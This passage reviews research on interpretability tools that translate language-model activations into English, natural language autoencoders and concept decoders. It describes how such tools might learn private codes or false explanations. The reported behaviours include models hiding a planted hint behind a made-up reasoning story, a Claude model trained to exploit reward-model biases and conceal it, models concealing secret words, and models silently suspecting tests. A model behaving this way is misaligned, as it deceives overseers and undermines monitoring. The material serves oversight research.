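The closest existing system to Turner's encoder and reporter is Huang and colleagues' Predictive Concept Decoders, from the AI research organisation Transluce. The encoder reads the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and picks 16 active concepts for each token (a word or piece of a word) from a dictionary of 32,768. The reporter, which the paper calls a decoder, is a copy of the same language model with a small set of trainable weights. It never receives the original activations. The encoder never receives the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

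In the first stage, the encoder and reporter train together. Llama processes two consecutive 16-token pieces of a web text, the encoder compresses Llama's activations on the second piece, and the reporter predicts the next 16 tokens. In the second stage, the encoder is frozen and the reporter answers questions about what Llama has assumed about a user, such as whether the user is married. The researchers used 78 attributes for training and kept gender and age for testing.

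The first stage had a problem much like the vanishing corrections in Turner's loop. After 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts had stopped appearing among the top 16 for any token. A concept that never reaches the reporter gets no correction from the reporter's errors, so it tends to stay unused. Huang and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that nudges inactive concepts towards activations they almost match, which kept over 90% of the concepts in use. The loss works because it acts on the encoder without going through the reporter. When they left it out, the dictionary covered fewer user attributes after 72 million tokens than after 36 million.

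After at least 36 million tokens of joint training, the reporter answered questions about gender and age roughly as well as LatentQA, a similar system that reads the activations without a bottleneck. The answers were much poorer when the encoder was a separately trained sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of concepts by rebuilding activations from them.

People might still prefer the separately trained sparse autoencoder, because its concepts were somewhat easier for a person to understand. When the researchers injected an idea such as "oceans" into Llama's activations, the sparse autoencoder found more concepts directly related to it than the jointly trained encoder did. Joint training gave better answers, but the value of Turner's scheme depends on beliefs with their ordinary meaning, so answer quality alone doesn't settle which training order is better.

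The reporter could also reveal information that Llama didn't report. The researchers gave Llama a secret hint containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. When Llama was asked afterwards how it got the answer, its explanations tended to cite a clever method, while the reporter often revealed the hint. In one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into giving forbidden instructions, the reporter identified the harmful request 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. In a more complicated jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the reporter's success rate, so the 16 concepts had left out relevant information.

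Training history affected the reporter even after the bottleneck was removed. On the jailbreaks, a reporter that first learned with the bottleneck and then read the full activations did substantially better than LatentQA, which has the same architecture and used the same data. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck had forced the reporter to attend to finer details.

None of this tests a bad encoder. Developers can check a user's gender or a planted hint, and the first stage rewards predicting text, not using a human's reasoning. The natural language autoencoders of 2026 describe a model's activations in English and rebuild them from the description. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a different training order for them, with a supervised warm start before joint training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports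 that training was unstable without the warm start.

### Starting with a weak predictor

A faithful first encoder also has to stay faithful as the predictor improves. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes for a strategy meant to ensure this. Developers train a series of increasingly powerful predictors *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub>, …, *M*<sub>*N*</sub>, with a reporter for each. They penalise only the complexity of the change from one reporter to the next, rather than the complexity of each reporter as a whole.

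Suppose the human simulator has a complexity of 10. An honest reporter for the first predictor has a complexity of 5, and its dictionary adds 2 more with each new predictor. By the fourth predictor, the honest reporter has a complexity of 11, so a penalty on the whole reporter would favour the simulator. A penalty on only the change from the previous reporter would still favour honesty, because updating the dictionary has a complexity of 2 and switching to simulation has a complexity of about 10. The center notes that machine learning researchers commonly hope for something similar, that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

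The center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, fundamentally different way of predicting the world. The center illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. One model might track every cell, while another tracks gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no natural halfway point between them. A predictor can still move gradually from one to the other by running both models and averaging their forecasts, giving the new model very little weight at first.

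The honest reporter can't change so gradually, because it needs a whole new dictionary as soon as the second method appears, however little weight that method has. If this dictionary has a complexity of 20 and a human simulator for the new method has a complexity of 10, adding the simulator increases the reporter's complexity less. The reporter may then translate honestly when the predictor stores a fact in the old way and simulate a human when the predictor stores it in the new way.

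This problem might be avoidable if the predictor learns to translate between its own methods, for instance by turning gliders back into cells when it needs more detail. The reporter could then rely on that translation. The center replies that the predictor may gain more by using the same capacity to improve the new method until it replaces the old one.

In Turner's scheme, this problem applies to the encoder, which holds the dictionary. Joint training already resembles the center's sequence with very small steps, since the encoder adjusts a little each time the predictor changes. The prediction loss might also reward honest translation of the new method, but only if such translation is the best way to use the imitator.

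### Does a good start last?

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tracked something similar during training for latent reasoning, in which a language model does its intermediate steps in its internal states instead of writing them out. The training method COCONUT starts with written steps and replaces one more with an internal state every five epochs (passes through the training data). Another method, CODI, uses six internal steps from the start.

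The main task was to work out which of two places can be reached through a chain of stated connections. For 405 test questions, the researchers changed one connection so that the other answer became correct. They measured how often a model that had answered the original question correctly switched to the new answer. A model that follows the connections should switch, but one that relies on a shortcut may not.

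With GPT-2, a small language model, COCONUT's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% between epochs 11 and 20, while the share of correct answers that followed the change fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. CODI's share was below 1% for the first 18 epochs and 3.8% at the checkpoint with the best validation score. Both patterns also appeared in a model with about a billion parameters. In GPT-2, replacing the internal states with noise changed the answers less and less as training went on, which suggests that the model came to rely less on those states.

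COCONUT's decline was caused by the removal of a written step, not by the amount of training. When Jin and colleagues postponed the move to the next stage by six epochs, the decline also came six epochs later. When they trained each new internal state to predict the first word of the concept that the missing step would have reached, 30% of correct answers followed the change at the end, compared with 10% in the standard run. Mixing in earlier examples with written steps helped only when the model could still write out some of its reasoning.

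The experiment doesn't test Turner's loop, because one model does all the reasoning and there is no separate encoder or reporter. But it is evidence against the hope that a good start is enough. The model had learned to follow the connections, then stopped when training no longer supervised a step, even as its accuracy improved. This is a reason to keep checking the simulated person's beliefs directly throughout training in Turner's scheme, wherever people know what those beliefs should be.

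Jin and colleagues also trained COCONUT on school maths problems in two formats, and the decline appeared in only one. The model's sensitivity to changes in the internal states fell during training when it chose between two answers, but rose when it had to produce the number itself. A shortcut may be easier to find when there are only two possible answers, as there are to the question of whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. But the two models also differed in other ways, so the format may not be the cause.

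## What happens when an encoder and its reader are trained together on a language model?

Natural language autoencoders are pairs of models, much like Turner's encoder and decoder, trained on the activations of real language models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced them in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of a language model. The first copy stays frozen and processes ordinary text, and the researchers take its activation at a chosen word from one of the middle or later layers. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word and writes four or five short English passages about it. The third copy, the reconstructor, is cut off after that layer. It reads the passages and rebuilds the activation.

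In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line, which ends with "rabbit".

### How the two networks learn

Let *h* be the original activation and *ĥ* the one that the reconstructor builds from the explanation. The loss is the average squared distance between them:

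*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error of always guessing the mean activation *h̄*:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect copy scores 1.

Both networks update at the same time, on the same batch of explanations. The reconstructor learns by regression, taking one gradient step that moves its output closer to the true activation. The verbaliser can't learn this way because the gradient doesn't pass through the random sampling of its words. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. In the version for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the better ones more likely. If four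 explanations lead to errors of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two updates as "not coupled". Within a step, the reconstructor is held fixed when the verbaliser's reward is computed, and the regression doesn't change the verbaliser. The networks still influence each other across steps. If the reconstructor came to ignore the opening sentence of every explanation, changing that sentence would not affect the reward, so the reward could not correct it. In Turner's scheme, a belief likewise stops being corrected when the reporter stops using it.

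| Turner's scheme | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Predictor, still learning | Original model, finished and frozen |
| Encoder | Verbaliser |
| Frozen human imitator | None; English text takes its place |
| Decoder | Reconstructor |
| Reporter, trained on human answers | A person or another language model reading the explanation |
| Prediction loss | Reconstruction error |
| Loss on human answers | None in the original method |

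The biggest difference is that only the reconstructor trains with the verbaliser. The person reading the explanations doesn't, so they can't adapt to a bad verbaliser by learning to simulate a human. Natural language autoencoders can therefore show whether joint training pulls an encoder away from the ordinary meaning of its output, but they can't show Turner's full loop. The English text is also a true bottleneck, as in the prize entries where a second AI had to guess the predictor's activations.

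### Why training needs a warm start

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started both networks as plain copies of the original model, training was unstable. The verbaliser had never encountered a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. In some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose, which means the reconstructor was learning to extract information from text that people could not read. This problem would not have been visible from the loss alone, which would have shown normal progress.

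The researchers therefore added a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of steps adding roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took about a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

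Claude writes these lists from the text alone, without seeing the activation. So the warm start trains the verbaliser to write what an intelligent reader would infer from the text, which is close to what a human-simulating encoder does. Anything more that the explanations reveal has to come from joint training or from abilities the verbaliser already had as a copy of the original model.

### Which model the KL penalty anchors to

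Joint training also includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the verbaliser's probabilities for its next word move away from those of a reference model. Leaving aside some details of the reward, training the verbaliser maximises

−‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² − *β* · KL(verbaliser, reference),

where *β* sets the weight of the penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit the warm start and this penalty together with keeping the explanations readable, since nothing in the reconstruction loss requires readable text.

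According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the reference is the verbaliser as it was just after the warm start. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, which applies the method to the open model Qwen3-8B, also uses the run's starting checkpoint as the reference and gives the penalty a weight of 0.01. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. In that method, the penalty instead compares the verbaliser with the original language model before any fine-tuning, and the original model sees only the generated text, not the activation.

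The choice of reference matters when an explanation is fluent but false. For example, a verbaliser might read the vault's predictor in an episode where the diamond is gone and write that the diamond is there. The original language model doesn't see the activation, so it might give that statement and the true one equal probability, and Chalnev's penalty would then not favour the true one. A warm-started verbaliser does see the activation. If the warm start taught it to report the diamond correctly, anchoring to it favours the true statement, much like the pressure *w* in the model of the inverted encoder. But if the warm start taught it to report what the footage suggests, the same penalty favours the false statement.

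### Do the two networks develop a hidden code?

Cunningham proposed rewriting an AI's notes to prevent hidden codes, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used rewriting to test for them. They paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, and then measured how well the reconstructor could still rebuild the activation. If the networks had hidden information in the choice or order of words, the FVE should have dropped sharply. It fell only a little, and the drop didn't grow during training.

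Two other rewrites, one that removed contradictory claims and one that compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, caused larger drops. The gap may have grown later in training, but these rewrites also remove information that an ordinary reader would notice, so they are poor evidence of a code. The small drops after translation don't rule out every kind of code, because a false statement remains false in French and the reconstructor could still use it as a signal for something else, as happened in Dingeto's synthetic experiments.

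An experiment with the couplet also suggests that the reconstructor uses words in something like their ordinary sense. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and rebuilt the activation from both versions. They then added the difference to the model's real activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

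Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that the reconstruction score alone cannot guarantee that the verbaliser's words have their ordinary meaning. For any trained pair, a fixed, reversible rule can be applied to the verbaliser's output, and the reconstructor can undo the rule before it reads. The rebuilt activations and every score based on them stay exactly the same. If the rule swaps "the diamond is there" with "the diamond is gone", people read the opposite of what they read before, so the verbaliser becomes an English version of the inverted encoder. The proof doesn't establish how likely training is to find such a pair, and it covers only reconstruction, not the KL penalty.

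To look for private conventions, Denamganaï gave the same explanations to a pair's own reconstructor and to one from another model family, and compared how well each picked out true accounts of a conversation. The pair's own reconstructor had no advantage for Qwen2.5-7B. For Gemma-3-12B, it did better by 12 percentage points, but it did worse than the other reconstructor when the accounts were worded differently.

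Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have not seen their systems turn to hidden codes after a warm start, but they write that it "seems likely" the method would eventually degenerate in this way with enough optimisation pressure. They also think the verbaliser might learn to copy the input text, and some explanations already quote whole sentences from it. Copying everything is impossible in their setup, because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the activations come from longer texts.

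### How many of the claims are true?

Even without a code, explanations can be wrong. In the couplet example, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims and check each against the text. For Claude Opus 4.6, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that 64% of claims about the theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about a particular person or thing and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, one explanation named a specific Korean chronicle when the text discussed Korean historical records but didn't mention that chronicle.

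The share of false claims stayed roughly flat as the FVE rose, which is surprising because true claims were more useful for reconstruction. Deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one, though both differences were noisy. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that one would expect this order if the reward measured how close a claim is to the subject, and truth helped only because true claims tend to be closest.

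The same paper distinguishes between identifying a state and explaining it. Suppose an explanation says that a state becomes active on words like "sorry", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The claim about the model's decision could then be false without making the reconstruction worse, and the checks described above wouldn't catch the error because they cover only claims about the text. A reporter in the vault example has a similar problem. People could easily check whether its explanation describes the footage correctly, but they need to know how the predictor interprets the footage.

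Writing quality fell steadily during training, which the researchers attribute to the lack of any reward for good writing. The logarithm they applied to the reward, for a reason that no longer holds, may be part of the cause. In informal tests, training without the logarithm was slower but gave better writing at the same FVE. In practice, they look for themes rather than trusting single claims. They give more weight to a claim if it recurs at several neighbouring words, since recurring claims are more often true.

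### Do explanations reveal more than the text?

Chalnev was sceptical about this from the start. The system used Qwen3-8B, a warm start on about 50,000 examples and 4,000 steps of joint training. Chalnev generated a description for each of 1,000 activations, rebuilt the activation from the description, and looked for the closest match among the originals. The closest match was the correct one 95.7% of the time. But Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the training cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good". For example, when the story was about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

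Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. A language model answered yes-or-no questions from the descriptions, while the probes answered them from the activations.

| Question about the text | Probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is it about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| What is the gender of the person in this biography? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
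| What language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The language result improved to 78.5% after training on text in several languages. The descriptions did worse still on arithmetic. When the model was about to give a two-digit answer, a probe could always read the first digit from the activation, but the description never contained the exact answer. So the activation held information that the verbaliser left out. Chalnev suspects that joint training reinforces whatever the verbaliser does at first, because the reconstructor learns to use whatever the verbaliser gives it, whether that is a description of the activation or a guess at the original text.

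Li and colleagues had already raised a related doubt in September 2025, in the study that found verbalisers relying on their own knowledge. A trained verbaliser based on Ministral-8B answered 61% of factual questions correctly from the activations, while the same model got 68% right from the text alone. When Ministral read activations from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on the six kinds of question was between 0% and 20%, whereas a copy of Llama scored between 41% and 84%. A verbaliser may therefore need to be closely related to the model it reads, but it then also shares much of that model's knowledge, which makes it harder to tell where an answer came from.

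If a fact can be worked out from the text, an explanation can't contain more information about it than the text does, as Denamganaï also proved. But the explanation may still be easier to use. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this with three things that Qwen3-8B seems to detect but can't report well: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. The researchers asked Qwen about each using 32 wordings. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from explanations of its activations than from the text.

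This looks like the kind of latent knowledge Turner's scheme is meant to extract. However, the facts were not hidden the way camera tampering is, since Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The warm start may also have contributed, because a stronger Claude model wrote the descriptions and could have taught the verbaliser to mention such facts.

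A direct comparison of true and false accounts gave weaker results. Denamganaï had a language model write short, true accounts of each of 96 conversations, then change one or two claims to produce up to eight false versions. A second language model had to pick the true account after reading only the autoencoder's explanation. For Qwen2.5-7B, this second model scored 61.5%, where chance is 50%. It still scored 56.3% when given an explanation from the wrong conversation, because the accounts themselves contained clues. The right explanation therefore closed only 12% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. The figure for Gemma-3-12B was 26%, while reading the conversation itself closed nearly all of the gap.

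The same judge scored 85.7% when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations. The explanations therefore identify a conversation much better than they separate true claims about it from false ones. Reconstruction training rewards the verbaliser for making an activation recognisable, but not for ruling out a false account that is nearly right.

### Evidence from models with something to hide

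The most encouraging result comes from an audit of a deliberately misaligned model. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models (the models that grade an AI's answers during training). They then taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved this way.

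Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent, without access to the model's training data, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when it could use a natural language autoencoder. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder was trained only on generic text, and some of its explanations mentioned the Oxford study by name.

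However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it already had a memory of the invented documents. Li and colleagues' findings raise the question of whether it read about the study from the activation or remembered it. A verbaliser trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, although it had the same memories and could have mentioned both. This suggests that the information came from the activation. The auditor benefits either way, but the verbaliser's output would be evidence for a faithful encoder only if the verbaliser read it from the activation.

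Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to isolate what a model learned from fine-tuning. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word, and had the verbaliser describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the models, and joint training on such differences improved the results on models not used in that training.

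Anthropic also uses the explanations to look for cases where Claude suspects a test but doesn't mention it. The explanations showed signs of such suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the signs became less frequent or stayed the same. Pushing the activations towards or away from the idea of being tested changed the signs in the expected direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a state that only registers an artificial-looking prompt would respond in the same way. The tests are evidence that some state tracks the difference between the prompts, but not that this state is a belief, as the verbaliser describes it.

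A test by Denamganaï is closer to the vault example because the text doesn't settle the question being tested, which is whether a hint changed the model's answer. The model answered a multiple-choice question without a hint and then with one, such as a professor's opinion. If it switched to the hinted answer, the hint had caused the change. In a matching prompt, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the hinted answer, so you need the run without a hint to tell them apart.

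A linear probe on the activation could partly distinguish the two cases. On two sets of questions, it scored 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma-3-12B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and readers of the explanations closed at most 8% of the gap to a perfect score. The activation therefore contained relevant information that the encoder didn't pass on. The test covered only one position in the text, just before the answer, and explanations at other positions might mention the hint.

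### When more training makes explanations less useful

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations became more informative as the FVE rose, on five tests and with three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* followed twelve training runs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds each and found less steady gains. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving and explanations kept getting better at revealing secret words, but they got worse at showing how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book was written.

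If the pair were stuck in a local minimum, its training loss would stop falling. Here the loss kept falling, so the decline has a different cause. The paper suggests that explanations have limited space, so details that help more with reconstruction replace details useful to an auditor. In that case, helping the pair escape a local minimum would not fix the problem, because lowering the loss no longer makes the explanations more useful.

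One remedy in the paper resembles the human answers in Turner's scheme. For 50 extra rounds, a judge rewarded claims it could confirm from the text or from likely continuations, and penalised those it found false. The explanations became more accurate and got little worse in other respects, except that they were less likely to report concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. When the judge was used from the beginning, the verbaliser learned to avoid errors more easily by writing vague, hedged descriptions. The judge neither rewarded nor penalised claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state.

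## Does joint training repair an encoder that starts out unfaithful?

Even if training rarely produces a bad pair, developers need to know whether it would repair one. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner ran the closest experiment in 2026, four years after Turner posed the question. They trained natural language autoencoders in which both networks had learned from false descriptions during the warm start. Reconstruction recovered almost completely, but more than 99% of the verbaliser's claims were still false at the end.

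The starting point resembles Turner's bad pair, since the second network has already adapted to an unfaithful encoder. In the 2022 scheme, human answers would penalise false beliefs about anything people can check. This experiment uses no human answers, so any correction has to come from reconstruction. It therefore tests whether the task alone pulls an encoder towards the truth, the pressure *w* in the model of the inverted encoder.

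### Three altered warm starts

Zhang and Turner ran the publicly released training code on Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 web documents instead of the usual 100,000. Joint training lasted up to 780 iterations. The runs differed only in the descriptions that Claude wrote for the warm start.

In one run, every description ended with Cato the Elder's line "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and the verbaliser learned to add it to every explanation. The line disappeared within 100 iterations of joint training.

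In another run, Claude wrote a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks, so cutting the last sentence would not have removed these remarks. Even so, only 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 iterations, and 0.6% after 200. At the end, two out of 1,000 still mentioned it, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for the city.

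For the false starting point, Zhang and Turner asked Claude for statements related to the text but entirely false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. To measure the effect, Claude Opus 4.8 split the verbaliser's explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and graded each claim against the text. Zhang and Turner call claims that pass "plausible" rather than "true", because a claim can be correct about the text and still misdescribe what the model is computing.

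| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The FVE figures after the warm start measure how well the reconstructor could work from Claude's own descriptions. The verbaliser's descriptions were less useful at that stage. Even in a later run with a normal start, they gave an FVE of only 0.35, so joint training had a lot to improve.

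Joint training reduced the difference in FVE between the two runs from 0.28 to 0.02. It also made the false-start explanations slightly more plausible, but they ended with only about a tenth of the normal run's share of plausible claims. The gap in plausibility narrowed mainly because the normal run lost almost two-thirds of its own share.

This decline may not happen in larger systems. Zhang and Turner tested one fairly small, dated model on a small dataset. In the Claude autoencoders described earlier, the share of false claims stayed roughly flat. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had an FVE of only 0.61 but made far more true claims than Zhang and Turner's best autoencoder.

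### Why Carthage went and the false claims stayed

The sentence about Carthage was the same in every explanation, so it gave the reconstructor no information about the activation. It also used up part of the 150-token limit. Replacing it with words that varied from one activation to the next reduced the error. The woven-in praise also took up extra space, since a metaphor about merchant fleets takes more words than a plain description of a list.

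However, a false claim can be informative. Suppose the verbaliser mentions Portuguese fishing villages whenever a text is about folk crafts, and Japanese pottery whenever it is about cooking. Both claims are false, but the reconstructor can learn which kind of activation goes with each. Correcting one of them might increase the reconstruction error until the reconstructor adapts. Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction, and a false claim made consistently can meet that standard as well as a true one.

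Zhang and Turner suggest that something like this may have happened, and that Claude's inventions followed patterns the reconstructor could learn. They also suggest that a few true words may have given the reconstructor most of the useful information. Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when asked to lie. In the arpilleras example, it correctly gave the last word as "wheat" and then invented a numbered list of grains to follow it.

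Reconstruction depends heavily on the description of the text's final words, which is typically the last of an explanation's three paragraphs. Earlier work had found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two hardly affects it. When Zhang and Turner trained an autoencoder on the last paragraphs alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations. The unfaithful explanations that training started from may therefore have been accurate about the final words, in which case the verbaliser could have made false claims elsewhere with little effect on reconstruction.

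### Was the false-start pair stuck?

A pair in a local minimum could produce these results, but so could several other kinds of pair. The small difference in FVE suggests that the false-start run found a solution nearly as good as the original run's. The later run with a normal start reached an FVE of only about 0.67, so the two normal runs differed from each other by more than the false-start run differed from the original.

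A companion to that later run trained the verbaliser to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. The verbaliser was bad at this, and the FVE after the warm start was only 0.19. After joint training it was 0.67, the same as in the later run. By then the explanations read like imitations of the original text. They often had the right subject and usually the right last word, but they included invented details. This was a quick experiment, but it adds a third style of explanation with about the same score.

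The pair is at a local minimum only if every small joint change increases the loss. This could happen if a verbaliser that mixes true and false claims is harder to read than one that is consistently false. But there is no direct sign of such a barrier in the run. FVE more than doubled during training, and the share of plausible claims rose slightly, though unevenly.

Training may also have stopped too early. At the average rate of improvement, the false-start verbaliser would have needed more than 8,000 further iterations to reach 7.6%, over ten times the length of the run. The estimate is rough, and the normal run might have fallen further in that time.

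The KL penalty could also have slowed the repair. In the standard method, its reference is the verbaliser just after the warm start, which here had learned to make false claims. Suppose this reference gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to an explanation without the Carthage sentence. Dropping the sentence then adds ln 1000 ≈ 7 to the KL term. If a true description needs twenty words, and the reference gives each a one-in-twenty chance, writing it adds 20 × ln 20 ≈ 60. The penalty could therefore discourage replacing false claims with true ones much more than it discourages dropping a fixed sentence.

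The woven-in praise was spread over many words and still disappeared quickly, which is evidence against the penalty having a strong effect. The penalty evidently allowed extensive rewriting when this improved reconstruction, so it could have kept the false claims in place only if replacing them with true ones did little to improve reconstruction.

A further experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would correct 10% of the claims in the false-start explanations, then 20%, and so on, without changing the final words or the length. They would train a new reconstructor on each version and plot the error.

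| Possible cause | Error as more claims become true | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Local minimum | Rises, then falls below its starting level | A start beyond the peak should lead to a truthful pair |
| Nearly equal solution | Stays about level | Longer training should not make the claims true |
| Training stopped early | Falls steadily | Longer training should make more claims true |
| KL penalty | Falls steadily | Removing the penalty, or using a truthful reference, should make more claims true |
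| True final words do most of the work | Stays about level | Falsifying the final words too should make the other claims matter more |

A peak in the error would not prove a local minimum, since there might be a path around the peak, as there was for the two arrows. The causes can also combine. For example, if the true final words are mostly what keeps the error low, true and false versions of the remaining claims will be nearly equally good solutions. This combination best explains the result on present evidence.

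### Readers from outside the pair

We can't detect a private code using the reconstructor that trained with the verbaliser, because that reconstructor has learned to decode it. In the model of the inverted encoder, *e* = *r* = −1 gives a loss of zero. Replacing the reporter with one that reads statements in their ordinary sense (*r* = 1) raises the loss to (1 + 1)² = 4. A faithful encoder (*e* = 1) would still have a loss of zero with the new reporter.

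However, the new reader has to learn from text other than the inverted encoder's output, or it will learn to reverse every statement too.

Dingeto turned this idea into a test of individual claims. Let *h* be the original activation and *ĥ* the rebuilt one. The reconstruction score is

*r̃* = (cos(*ĥ*, *h*) − floor) / (1 − floor),

where "floor" is the average similarity between a rebuilt activation and the activation of an unrelated text. The score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match. A claim is "grounded" if changing it alone to a false alternative lowers the score by more than a threshold such as 0.05. A private code is wording that is grounded but false, and that loses its effect when an independent reconstructor reads it.

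In one of the synthetic stories, a character called Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbaliser's description put Mia at a market with a mirror, yet the reconstruction score was still 0.94. The reconstructor depended on the false words and hardly at all on the correct name. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, but changing "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01.

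When an independent reconstructor was given explanations like these, the overall score fell by 0.17 to 0.38. A reconstructor that was simply worse would also have weakened the effect of the true details, but that effect stayed intact. The result was similar when the independent reconstructor was trained on descriptions with different sentence structures, so it didn't depend on the two reconstructors having seen the same templates.

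Dingeto found a different failure in a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Its explanations had a reconstruction score of 0.84, but only about 2% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded. That figure is a lower limit because the method misses some claims that matter. Paraphrasing the explanations reduced the score only to 0.75, while hiding their content words reduced it to 0.04, so reconstruction depended on the general subject but on very few of the individual facts. Those facts were also hard to find in the activations with linear probes, so the verbaliser may have been making up details that it could not read from them.

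Denamganaï expected to find a private dialect in this kind of autoencoder and tested for one by having an outside model paraphrase the explanations. Denamganaï measured damage as the distance the rebuilt activation moved, relative to its distance from the activation that an explanation of a different conversation would produce. The median paraphrase caused damage of 0.021, compared with 0.152 for shuffling the original words. Some dependence on the verbaliser's style remained, since paraphrases did slightly more damage than replacing the same amount of wording with the verbaliser's own alternatives. About 5% of paraphrases caused damage above 0.25, and these could not be identified from the text.

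Reconstructors from other model families can also use much of what these verbalisers write. Denamganaï cites an analysis by Audrey Anurin in which switching to another model's reconstructor removed roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from joint training.

The same exchange could show whether the false claims helped reconstruction in Zhang and Turner's experiment. The reconstructor from the normal run would read the false-start explanations. If the FVE stayed near 0.68, the true final words and the general subject would be enough to explain it. If the FVE fell sharply while the final words kept their effect, the false claims would be working as a code.

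This method can't detect every unfaithful encoder. An encoder that simulates a human writes "the diamond is there" in ordinary English, and every reader will interpret it the same way. Two pairs trained on the same false descriptions might also share a code, so the independent reader needs a different warm start.

### Rebuilding an activation and ruling out a falsehood

Denamganaï studies these autoencoders as a case of emergent communication, in which artificial agents develop a way to communicate by playing a game together. During training, the verbaliser and reconstructor play a "generative" game, scored only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, so the verbaliser's message never has to rule out other activations.

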